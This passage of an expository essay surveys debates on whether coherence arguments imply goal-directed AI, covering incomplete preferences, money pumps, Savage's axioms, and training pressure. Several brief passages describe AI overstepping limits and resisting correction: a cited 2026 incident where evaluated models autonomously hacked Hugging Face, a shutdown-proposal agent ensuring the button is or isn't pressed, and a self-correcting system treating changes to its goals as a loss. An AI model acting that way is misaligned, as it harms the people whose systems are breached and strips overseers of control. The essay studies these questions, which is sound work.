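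A contract made in advance can help them. John agrees not to veto exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees not to veto exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, the contract could leave one of them worse off, so each promise takes effect only with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

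Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 40 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 30 percent. The contract moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the chances become 30, 30 and 40 percent. David's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2, and John's from 2 to 2.1.

Wentworth and Lorell argued that something similar is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. Such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences, and once no gaps of this kind remain, a utility function can represent them. They concluded that avoiding dominated strategies does imply utility maximization, though they presented the argument as an intuitive sketch and hoped someone else would make it rigorous.

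Thornley replied that they had considered only agents that judge each trade separately. He proposed a broader version of his rule, which he called the Caprice Rule. It treats an agent with preference gaps as having several utility functions, like David's and John's, and applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, they will accept anchovy first, without needing a contract.

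Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that their characters were oddly inconsistent, since they planned ahead when they signed the contract but not when they traded. They thought this was still realistic in some cases, such as when a designer who thinks ahead chooses the preferences of an agent that doesn't. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but said it was a different argument from the traditional one, in which the agent itself sees that it must maximize expected utility. AI designers who think ahead might decide to leave the gaps in an agent's preferences.

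He added that filling a gap does not always reduce losses. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would later lead to an offer of A+. In the other, choosing A would later lead to an offer of B+. The agent misses an improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B, or flips a coin. Filling the gap helps only if one situation is more likely. If the first has a probability of 60 percent, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement 40 percent of the time. Only an agent with foresight can do better, and such an agent can use the Caprice Rule.

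Wentworth was not convinced by such small examples, because they leave out most of the trades possible in a realistic environment. He also pointed out that the agents in them were indifferent to filling the gaps in their preferences, and that none preferred to keep them.

Thornley admitted that this was a serious problem for his shutdown proposal. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, but an agent with a preferential gap between X and Y has no such reason to protect the gap. If it later came to prefer X, it would choose X, and it does not object to that outcome now. So an agent can avoid sure losses without completing its preferences, but it may also not object if something else completes them.

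### Offers the agent does not expect

Knowing every future offer is a strong assumption. One of Thornley's readers compared it to claiming you can beat any chess player whose moves you know in advance. An agent without this knowledge might turn down two options at different times and later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them, and either choice would break Thornley's rule. The reader considered the rule a complicated substitute for consistent preferences, which give the same protection.

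Thornley answered that an agent can treat uncertain future offers as part of a lottery. Suppose it can keep A or take B, and taking B gives it a 50 percent chance of being offered A+. If the agent thinks it would accept that offer 20 percent of the time, taking B amounts to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of A+ and a 90 percent chance of B. If the agent prefers this lottery to A, it will take B. If it has no preference, it can keep A without following a dominated strategy, because the lottery is not better by its own standards.

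This depends on whether an agent can reasonably fail to prefer the lottery. Thornley gave the example of a person choosing a career who cares about money and love but is unsure how to weigh them. Accounting scores 10 for money and 0 for love, accounting with a small raise scores 11 and 0, and music scores 0 and 10. The person considers two weightings, 60 percent money and 40 percent love, and the reverse. They prefer one career to another only if it does at least as well under both weightings and better under at least one.

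| Option | Score if money has more weight | Score if love has more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 4 |
| Accounting with a raise | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Music | 4 | 6 |
| 10% accounting with a raise, 90% music | 4.26 | 5.84 |

Accounting with a raise beats ordinary accounting in both columns. The lottery beats ordinary accounting in only one, so the person does not have to prefer it.

Another commenter still thought that they should. Whatever happens, the lottery gives the person either something better than accounting or something they don't rank below it. Thornley showed that this principle leads to circular preferences. By the commenter's reasoning:

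- The album is better than a coin flip between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar.
- That coin flip is better than the egg.
- The egg is better than a coin flip between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar.
- That coin flip is better than the album.

The commenter eventually accepted that the Caprice Rule protects an agent from money pumps, but thought such an agent would behave just like a utility maximizer. Thornley disagreed, because his agent could trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then refuse to trade A for B+. The commenter replied that a utility maximizer who liked A best might do the same, reaching A by a roundabout route. They were using different standards. A utility function can usually explain where an agent ends up after one series of trades, but it cannot explain an agent that reliably chooses A+ over A but only sometimes chooses B when the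 alternative is A or A+.

Thornley argued that when an agent does not foresee an offer at all, missing an improvement gives it no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed. He compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The comparison works less well for an agent that later discovers its losses, or whose designers record them.

### Petersen's formal version

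In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen worked out when a rule like Thornley's succeeds. He distinguished unexploitable agents, whose preferences never compel them to accept a sure loss, from opportunistic agents, which never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when their preferences would permit it.

Being unexploitable is easy. Petersen proved that when options involve no chance, even an agent that considers only its current choice is unexploitable if no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference, a condition weaker than transitivity. But such an agent could still move from A+ to B to A by making arbitrary choices, so it is not opportunistic.

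To fix this, Petersen proposed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the whole plans that its preferences allow now and discards any that were strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. In the egg example, the plan that ends with the egg alone was worse from the start than keeping the egg and the dollar, so the agent discards it and may follow either of the other two.

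Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule are opportunistic, even under uncertainty. For an agent that picks a plan at each step and starts on it, his proof requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition would fail if someone predicted the agent's plans and adjusted the offers accordingly. His proof does not need the condition for an agent that reasons backward from its possible final choices.

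Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which he called trammelling, and thought it would not. He imagined a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off toward the water.

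That argument does not cover choices the agent never imagined. Petersen proved that if these lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If new outcomes appear, the agent may have to choose in a fixed way between some unranked options, but not between all of them. For example, suppose it can compare eggs that come with different amounts of money, and albums likewise, but never an egg with an album. It will learn to pick the best available egg offer over other egg offers and the best album offer over other album offers, but its choice between those two will remain arbitrary.

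The limit depends on the options falling into separate groups like these, which they often don't in real preferences. Someone who can't choose between the egg and the album might still take the egg with a million dollars over the album, so the two groups are partly comparable. Petersen's result does not establish how far trammelling could go in such a case.

Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. After that, he argued, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Under Thornley's shutdown proposal, such an AI might make sure either that someone presses the shutdown button or that nobody does. Petersen replied that the range of plans the agent could have chosen reveals the gaps in its preferences. That is a fair answer about what the agent prefers, but people who need to switch off an AI will care more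 about the plan it actually follows.

### Bales: exploitation may not be worth avoiding

The philosopher Adam Bales set out his simple version of the coherence argument to criticize it. He rejected the three claims he identified behind the argument: that a threat of exploitation supports every axiom, that AGI will avoid exploitation, and that describing AGI as an expected utility maximizer helps people predict what it will do.

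Unlike Thornley, he suspected that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which was to model how AI systems behave. His objection to the first claim was about continuity. Nobody had found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 1 percent risk, and so on, however small the risk becomes.

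Spending the penny is not a sure loss, because it reduces a real risk, though it may look foolish. Bales gave the example of an AI designed to promote wellbeing that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. A swindler could not necessarily exploit it by promising an infinite benefit for £100, because the AI would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether some other use of the £100 had a better chance of doing infinite good.

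Bales made a more practical case against the second claim. Company boards operate in a ruthless environment, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

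A money pump is dangerous only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right things to trade. Such a person might find it easier to use fraud or threats, which also work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Making an AI consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. And always choosing as if maximizing expected utility can take an impossible amount of computation.

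Bales described a further problem for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor consistent preferences, it has to change one of these, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C. An AI with circular preferences may therefore have a reason not to remove them from the systems it builds.

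These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will be immune to every possible money pump. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it will avoid common and serious mistakes, and Bales accepted that development would probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often encounter. Like Shah, he rejected the third claim because any behavior fits some utility function.

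### Maximizing expected utility and still accepting something worse

Thornley argued that an agent can avoid dominated options without maximizing expected utility. A 2026 result concerns an agent that does maximize expected utility but is still willing to accept a dominated option. The result applies to the theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts alone, where an act is an option whose results depend on the state of the world, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given.

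*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, shows that when there are countably infinitely many states (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end), no preferences satisfy both all of Savage's axioms and a simple principle. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some event with positive probability.

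For example, suppose one of these states must occur, but the agent gives each a probability of 0. Savage's axioms lead to such probabilities because they imply that every event has a part with any given share of its probability. A single state has no smaller parts, so its probability must be 0.

Act *f* has a utility of 10 in every state. Act *g* has a utility of 10 + 1/*n* in state *n*, so it yields 11 in state 1 and 10.5 in state 2. *g* is better in every state. But the first thousand states together have a probability of 0, so they don't affect the average, and in all the others *g* is better by less than 1/1,000. Its average advantage is therefore less than 1/1,000. Leaving out the first million states shows in the same way that it is less than 1/1,000,000. Since this works for any finite number of states, the average advantage must be 0. The two acts have the same expected utility, and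 the agent is indifferent between them.

The example relies on finitely additive probability, in which the probabilities of separate events add up when there are finitely many events, but not necessarily when there are infinitely many. Most mathematicians use countable additivity, which requires the probabilities in an infinite list to add up as well. This rules out the agent in the example, because it gives probability 0 to each event in an infinite list. Those zeros add up to 0, even though one of the events is certain to happen.

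A reader of the post raised this objection and said that finite additivity had largely fallen out of favor. The author agreed that the result does not apply under countable additivity, but pointed out that Savage's theory could then cover only a restricted collection of sets of states, while Savage wanted it to cover all of them. The author thought that an AGI, being general, should be able to evaluate every act. This is a weak reply, since an AI can be very general without evaluating acts that depend on sets nobody could describe.

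When there are uncountably many states, the proof also needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about which sets exist. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the result conditional and lists several ways to block it. Besides countable additivity, these include adding dominance as an axiom and restricting the acts, the consequences or the states.

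The economist Wakker had already given an example of this kind of problem in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993), where an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms but will exchange an act for another that is certain to turn out worse. The newer work proves that every set of preferences that satisfies the axioms has this flaw, given the assumptions about states and sets.

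Neither result gives a trader an easy way to exploit an AI. According to the 2026 post, the agent is only indifferent between the two acts, and turning this into a series of losing trades would require further assumptions. Wakker also showed that the problem disappears for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which covers any choice in which a computer distinguishes only a limited number of results.

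## The reply from selection: training and self-correction remove wasteful behavior

Shah and Thornley both asked what the theorems prove. In March 2021 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, argued that this test was too strict. High fuel prices make large cars less common without stopping anyone from owning one. Similarly, inconsistency may have disadvantages that make it rarer in advanced AI, even though no theorem rules it out.

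### From weak goals to stronger ones

One of Grace's two criticisms of Shah was that he reasoned about logical implication, while predicting AI requires probabilities. Even if every sequence of behavior fits some utility function, so that coherence rules out no sequence, coherence could still make some sequences much less likely than others.

Shah might answer that if every system already counts as coherent, there is nothing to correct and the probabilities stay the same. Grace's second criticism was that fitting a utility function to a system's behavior does not show that the system is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behavior. She imagined a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Shah's construction provides a utility function for it, but Alex may have conflicting preferences, none of them for that exact series of twitches. If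 Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it will, and its behavior will change too.

Her more realistic example was Assistant-Bot, which arranges its owner's gym membership. It offers $5 a week for a basic membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week but can't attend the morning classes, which is worse than the $5 membership.

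An observer could interpret this as consistent by supposing that the bot likes agreeing to offers. But suppose the bot really has separate preferences for its owner to have a membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs them differently each time. It treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 when it bought them and no more than $1 when it gave them up. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason by its own standards to change. If it consistently valued the classes at $3, it would pay $7 and refuse the discount. If it consistently valued them at $1.50, it would keep the $5 membership. Either way, it would stop wasting money and still arrange gym memberships.

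Grace described three ways such losses could affect AI. A system might correct itself, its makers or a selection process might correct it, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones. She focused on the first and expected the others to be similar, though she said she hadn't thought them through.

On Shah's account, the twitching robot is perfectly consistent, so making a system more consistent might be harmless. Grace therefore needed a reason to expect correction to produce goals instead of twitching. She suggested that a corrected system will usually resemble the original, with less internal conflict. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or to ride a dolphin.

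Grace also suggested that consistent systems waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. Any one of the three would get further alone. From these two ideas, she concluded that a system that becomes more consistent will generally pursue much the same things as before, but more effectively, and that few systems would turn into twitching robots, especially if they started out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

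The most important part of this argument, the idea that corrected systems resemble the originals, also limits it. If correction changes little, only a system that started with something like goals will end up with strong ones.

Grace didn't know how strong the pressure is, so she did not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. People still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She noted that this is uncertain evidence about machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans that long. Evolution may also have favored some apparent inconsistency, for example because hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

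### When a system would correct itself

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote two weeks later, lists roughly four conditions for a system to correct itself without outside help. Assistant-Bot would have to meet all of them:

- It must detect the inconsistency. This could be difficult if the problem lies in how many preferences relate to one another and the bot has no easy access to them.
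- The likely loss must be large enough to matter. The bot might have better things to do than save a dollar a week.
- The loss must motivate it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the dollar was good, because it approved of every step that led there.
- It must be able to change its own preferences.

A system can also meet these conditions and still find an easier solution than becoming consistent. A reader of Grace's post observed that a system could easily fix just the particular trades in which it is exploited, which would reduce the pressure to change anything else. For example, Assistant-Bot could adopt a rule against accepting more than one offer from the same gym. It would save the dollar but might make the same mistake when it buys a phone plan.

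Makers can correct a system without waiting for it to notice a problem, but they want it to share their preferences, which is different from wanting it to be coherent. Grace gave the example of an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is not inconsistent. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a good reason to change the AI. AI Impacts accepts that in such cases coherence may add little to the makers' ordinary wish for an AI that shares their preferences. Their corrections would make an AI about as consistent as their wishes for it.

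### What counts as a preference

Ngo thought that Grace had answered the wrong question. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's post, he wrote that the main thing missing from the debate was an explanation of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility, rather than a better argument that AGIs will be such agents.

Grace's reply to Shah relies on a system having internal preferences separate from its behavior. But in a footnote she suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection still applies. He sympathized, because he thought cognitive science was not advanced enough to define preferences any other way.

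The post had already addressed part of this problem with an example of two parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. The example illustrates well how internal conflict can be real before it affects behavior. It is less helpful for finding such conflict in a neural network, because people know what it means for a person to want to swim, but nobody has an equally clear account of what it means for part of a network to want something.

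Ngo compared expected utility with health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always good. People also die if they suffer too much damage, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what a person's health points are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on forecasting AI, thought the comparison supported the other side. He imagined a proof that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as though every patient had health points, and that a bullet in the thigh takes five points from anyone. He thought such a proof would be a great advance even if nobody could define damage. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for deciding whom to treat. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong, because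 health points don't describe cells or metabolic pathways. Ngo thought researchers who design AGI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, and neglect the roles of concepts, instincts and desires.

Grace made a broad prediction about which systems will change, so her argument is closer to the doctors' choice of patients than to the design of a liver. She can leave many details of cognition open, but she needs a way to identify the systems that have preferences, since the pressure she described applies only to them.

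### Where the goals come from

Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. Her reconstruction of the original argument began with advice to assign consistent values to "whatever things you care about", which assumes that the agent cares about something. He accepted that the argument works if an agent cares about fairly simple things. He had been criticizing people who claimed that a superintelligent agent would follow principles of rationality, therefore maximize expected utility, and therefore seek power and kill everyone. That argument gives no reason why the agent would care about anything.

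On balance he expected superintelligent systems to have goals, but he didn't think this was obvious, and he thought it would depend on how people built them. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems, programs that apply large collections of specialist knowledge, that would not care about things in any useful sense. He also questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, cared about anything.

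Grace responded by distinguishing two degrees of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She then restated the argument:

1. People will build superintelligent machines.
2. These machines will weakly have goals, for various reasons.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and so to have goals strongly.
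4. Therefore people will have superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Grace asked Shah whether he rejected only the second step, and he said that was basically right. He thought it was a relatively weak step in the existing arguments and that mathematics alone could not establish it. He found the third step reasonable but, like Grace, did not know how strong the pressure would be. She thought it probably vanishes for a system with no goals at all. It might become substantial as soon as a system has slight goals, or it might stay weak until the system is close to maximally goal-directed. Ngo doubted the third step because he didn't know what it meant, not because he thought it was false.

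Another reader doubted that a single scale from weak to strong was enough. Animals pursue several goals at once and often settle for less than they could get of each. Obsession and addiction are strongly directed, yet they have not come to dominate in intelligent animals. An agent can balance many goals consistently, so this doesn't refute Grace, but it does suggest that an agent could become much less wasteful without becoming single-minded.

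Part of the disagreement was about the word "imply". Shah's original title said that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behavior, and Grace replied in her own title that they "imply a force" for it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observed that "imply" in everyday English usually means making something more likely, while Shah meant logical implication. He suggested "entail", and the post is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Grace offered a second explanation for the confusion. She had always taken coherence arguments to be about the step from weak goals to strong ones, so she had read Shah's title as denying that step.

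### The 2026 exchange

In the second half of 2026, a commenter who had written about coherence before wrote that Shah's post completely missed how the argument works. Starting from the usual example of circular preferences over fruit, the commenter argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles like this. Natural selection also penalizes such behavior in animals, the commenter said, which is why their everyday behavior mostly looks like the pursuit of ranked desires.

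The commenter then considered the reply that an AI might place infinite value on histories that contain circular trades. The commenter granted that such an AI would be consistent, but argued that training in an arbitrary environment would eliminate such preferences, along with any that favored running in circles and wasting energy. Grace had already listed selection by makers as one source of pressure, and Yudkowsky's Arbital article had mentioned training, but the commenter used training as a direct answer to Shah's utility functions over histories.

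As evidence, the commenter cited a break-in that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026, in which two models the company was evaluating autonomously compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). The commenter argued that AIs with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. That is reasonable, because breaking into a company's systems usually takes many steps toward the same result. The incident is good evidence that trained models can organize their behavior around an outcome during one task, but weaker evidence that they want the same things from one task to the next.

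Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument needs two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to the agent, then a highly competent version of it will seek power and resources.

Byrnes thought Shah had shown only that nobody can leave out the first part, because some desires do not lead to danger however competently an agent satisfies them. His example was a desire to reject all planning and take random actions without regard for the future, where greater competence would only make the agent better at acting randomly.

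Byrnes agreed that the commenter had given one possible reason for the first part, that people may train AI systems in ways that make them care about outcomes. He thought developers were already doing so, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines whether the AI has succeeded, for example by running the code it wrote. He had other reasons too, and strongly expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and he thought the possibility that they might not was important for alignment research. He also suspected that the commenter's earlier writings had assumed the first part without defending it, and that this was a real oversight and not just a simplification for teaching.

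The title again drew criticism from one participant, who thought the post made a valid point but called the title false and said it had led many people astray. The participant noted that Shah had treated systems that maximize reward as a separate source of danger, and argued that developers now train AI to do roughly that. If so, Shah's own position would give strong reasons to expect goal-directed behavior from current methods. But training a system to maximize reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward. It may instead learn habits that happened to earn reward during training.

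A defender of the title replied that coherence arguments usually begin with an agent that skillfully satisfies its own preferences. If those preferences are not about outcomes, there are no grounds for calling the agent incoherent. Redefining coherence as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes would imply goal-directedness, but mostly because the definition already includes it.

The defender had noticed that in the 2026 version of the money pump, the agent loses by the standards of whoever grades the training, rather than by its own standards as in the original.

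### Two ways of removing waste

Omohundro's self-improving system judges waste by its own goals, so it must have goals before it starts. It must also be able to study its own design, foresee the losses its preferences would cause, and rewrite itself. Training requires only a score, some variation in the system's behavior, and enough attempts for wasteful behavior to lower the score.

If the delivery robot's rules give no weight to time, it has no reason of its own to stop making its circular battery exchanges, which take three minutes, but training can still remove them. Suppose programmers train the robot in one-hour runs, with a point for each delivery, and a delivery takes ten minutes. In half of the runs, the robot makes the exchanges after every delivery and completes four deliveries. In the other half, it skips the exchanges and completes six, so the average is five. The training program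 makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and the actions in other runs less likely, so the exchanges gradually disappear without the robot having to detect them or give weight to the lost time.

As an answer to Shah, training has an advantage over self-correction because it can remove waste from a system that has no goals yet. But it removes only behavior that lowers the score. If the programmers also gave the robot a point for each battery exchange, an hour of circling would earn 60 points and an hour of deliveries only 6, so training would reinforce the circling. If the exchanges damaged the batteries after a month, training in one-hour runs would never penalize the damage.

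Training may also leave wasteful behavior in rare situations, as evolution did with Omohundro's bird and the car bumper. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to be more thorough than evolution, so the 2026 argument relies on the kind of process he considered weaker.

Self-correction can also fail because the system lacks access to its own preferences or adopts an easy fix. Even a successful correction may have more than one possible result. Assistant-Bot, for example, could end up with either of two valuations of the morning classes. Bales argues that an AI with circular preferences may also have a reason to leave them in its successor.

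It is harder to tell how much training reveals about a system's goals. Shah's twitching robot, which acts only twice, has eight possible policies. Suppose it holds a full glass of water, and training rewards it only if nothing has spilled by the end. Any twitch spills some water, so six policies fail. The other two both keep the robot still, and differ only in what it would do after a first twitch. If a fault later makes it twitch once, one policy will then keep it still and the other will make it twitch again, and training gave no reason to expect one rather than the other.

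Shah's mathematical point still holds after training, because his construction provides a utility function for each of the eight policies. Training does change which policies people are likely to encounter, which was Grace's point about probability. But neither of the two successful policies has to involve caring about water, since a robot that never moves would pass this test.

More varied training would make that less likely. If the robot had to carry the glass up stairs, around children and across a moving deck, a fixed list of movements would fail. A robot that tracked the water and adjusted its movements to keep it in the glass would do much better. Varied training therefore favors systems whose actions depend on their likely results, which is the best support that training offers for the first part of Byrnes's analysis. The support is weaker for systems such as Drexler's translation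 program if developers grade each translation separately, because the program then gets no credit for influencing anything that happens afterward.

The two processes could also work in sequence. Varied training on long tasks might produce a system that weakly has goals, which is the step Shah found doubtful, and the system might then correct its remaining inconsistencies in the way Grace described. This would matter for human control, because the people who choose the training score decide what counts as a mistake only until the system starts correcting itself. It would then judge mistakes by its own goals, and might treat further attempts to change those goals as a loss to avoid.

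## The reply from content: goals about outcomes, simple goals and typical goals

Shah's construction works for every policy because it lets utility depend on anything, including the agent's own actions and everything that happened before them. Some defenders of the coherence argument answered that such functions should not count. If a utility function must be about outcomes in the world, or must be simple, fewer kinds of behavior will maximize one. Other researchers allowed a wide range of functions and asked what most of them would lead an agent to do.

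### Utility over final outcomes

In a 2019 discussion with Shah, during LessWrong's review of the previous year's posts, Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to claim that all behavior maximizes expected utility. In his view, a coherence theorem starts with some notion of resources or outcomes, and it becomes trivial only if someone chooses a trivial notion, such as entire histories of the universe. Even the bacterium *E. coli* has to use limited resources efficiently. If energy is the resource, coherence has testable implications for how the bacterium looks for food. For example, it should not burn energy swimming back and forth between two patches of sugar without feeding at either.

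Wentworth added that Shah's argument is weaker when people know what a system would do in situations it never meets. Shah agreed that utility maximization is not vacuous in that case. He may have conceded too much, since his construction already covers what an agent would do after histories that never happen. Knowing what a system would do in those situations weakens his argument only if different histories can lead to the same outcome, which depends on how much detail people use to describe outcomes.

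Shah mainly answered that the argument he was criticizing assumes only that an AI is intelligent, so it gives no information about the AI's resources or what it would do in other situations. He accepted that what counts as a limited resource is often obvious for a particular system, and that coherence theorems then have content. Wentworth thought this was fair, but complained that many readers had concluded that coherence arguments rarely apply to real systems.

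In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth proved a simple case in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and utility depends only on the final state.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. It has one move left, so it can go to either of the other places or stay where it is, and its policy is always to stay. When it starts in the kitchen, staying is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the garage. When it starts in the garage, staying is optimal only if the garage is worth at least as much as the kitchen. The two must therefore be worth the same. The same reasoning applies to the garden, so the policy is optimal only if the robot values all three places equally.

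Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. It identifies the policies that are optimal only for a utility function that values all final states equally. They are exactly those whose choices force all final states to have equal utility, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

In the three-room world there are 27 policies, because the robot has three options in each of three rooms. The theorem rules out the six in which no two starting rooms lead to the same room. Under each of the other 21, there is at least one room the robot never chooses, so a utility function that ranks that room last will fit. With ten rooms, the theorem rules out only about 0.04 percent of policies, although most of the rest fit only if many rooms are tied for best. The theorem shows that utility maximization can have content, but it has little in this example.

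Wentworth pointed out that the result depends on having no rewards along the way. If the robot received utility for each move, a large enough reward for staying still would make its policy optimal again. He compared this to electric fields. With the right charges, any field is possible, but in empty space only certain fields are. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does far from the things it cares about. He concluded that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximized utility over distant outcomes, and that an incoherent system must be concerned mainly with things close to it in time.

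The proof involves no traders or money pumps, and it extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If the robot's choices always come within 0.1 units of the best available and it stays put, then no two rooms differ in value by more than 0.1. However, Wentworth acknowledged that the proof fails if the agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, which is normal for a real AI.

Readers soon found that the theorem also depends on how people describe the states. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one reader imagined a building with two prize rooms. An agent goes to room A if it enters by the front door and to room B if it enters by the side door. If the final states are just rooms, the agent's choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable. But if each state includes a record of how the agent got there, reaching A from the front door and reaching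 A from the side door are different states, and the choices can be optimal even if the prizes differ in value. Byrnes added that if an agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever rejoin, every path is the best way to reach its endpoint.

Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. Ngo's example of the traveler who comes home sunburned raises the same problem, but Byrnes did not think it mattered much in practice. Someone's preference for never using their little finger might be equivalent to an absurdly complicated preference about air molecules on January 1, 2050. But many different courses of action lead to outcomes that no one could tell apart by measurement. An agent that cares only what a ledger records in 2050 could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack into the ledger, while an agent that cares about its own conduct could not make up for bad behavior this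 way.

Keith Wynroe, another participant, accepted the theorem but asked why a superintelligence should have an interesting utility function. Wentworth answered that developers will train AI to use resources efficiently, because they care about those resources and can easily measure them. He also argued that long-term planning itself requires coherence about distant outcomes. Wynroe thought there was still a large gap between having preferences about a resource and single-mindedly maximizing it.

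Byrnes suggested starting instead from the claim that systems with preferences about the distant future are dangerous, and then discussing whether people will build them. Wentworth's theorem does not address that question.

### How long is the utility function?

Another way to restrict utility functions is to exclude complicated ones. In the same discussion, a participant, dxu, argued that rewriting a moral rule as a utility function over histories of the universe would probably take about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits. Switching programming languages wouldn't help, dxu argued, because a program in one language can run in another if you add a translator of fixed length. A language in which the function was short would therefore need an impossibly long translator.

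Wynroe doubted that the functions would be anywhere near this long, and the twitching robot supports him. Its utility function only has to check whether the latest action was a twitch, which takes one line. For a more complicated policy, a program can run the policy, compare the result with what the agent did, and output 1 or 0. Shah's function therefore never needs to be much longer than the policy it comes from. A figure like dxu's would make sense for a table with a separate entry for every possible arrangement of 10⁸⁰ switches, but the function doesn't have to be written as a table.

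The claim is more plausible if utility can depend only on the distant future. A utility function defined on the positions of molecules in 2050 can't easily be made to reward a robot for twitching today. Even so, a short program could in principle run the laws of physics backwards and check whether the robot had twitched, though this would take an impossible amount of computation.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a more useful definition, under which a system's behavior is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system as an expected utility maximizer. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the world and calculated the utility of every possible movement would be longer and no more accurate, so the robot's behavior is not goal-directed.

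Fernandez also offered a version based on effort instead of length. A person could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but it is usually much easier to ask which move would help it win. Shah replied that for many people without technical training, the best way to predict a laptop is to imagine that it has goals, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version based on effort, which depends on what the observer knows, but not to the one based on length.

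Another reader pointed out a practical difficulty. To find out whether an AI is best described as having goals, people have to work out how it behaves, and by then they could check directly whether it will deceive them.

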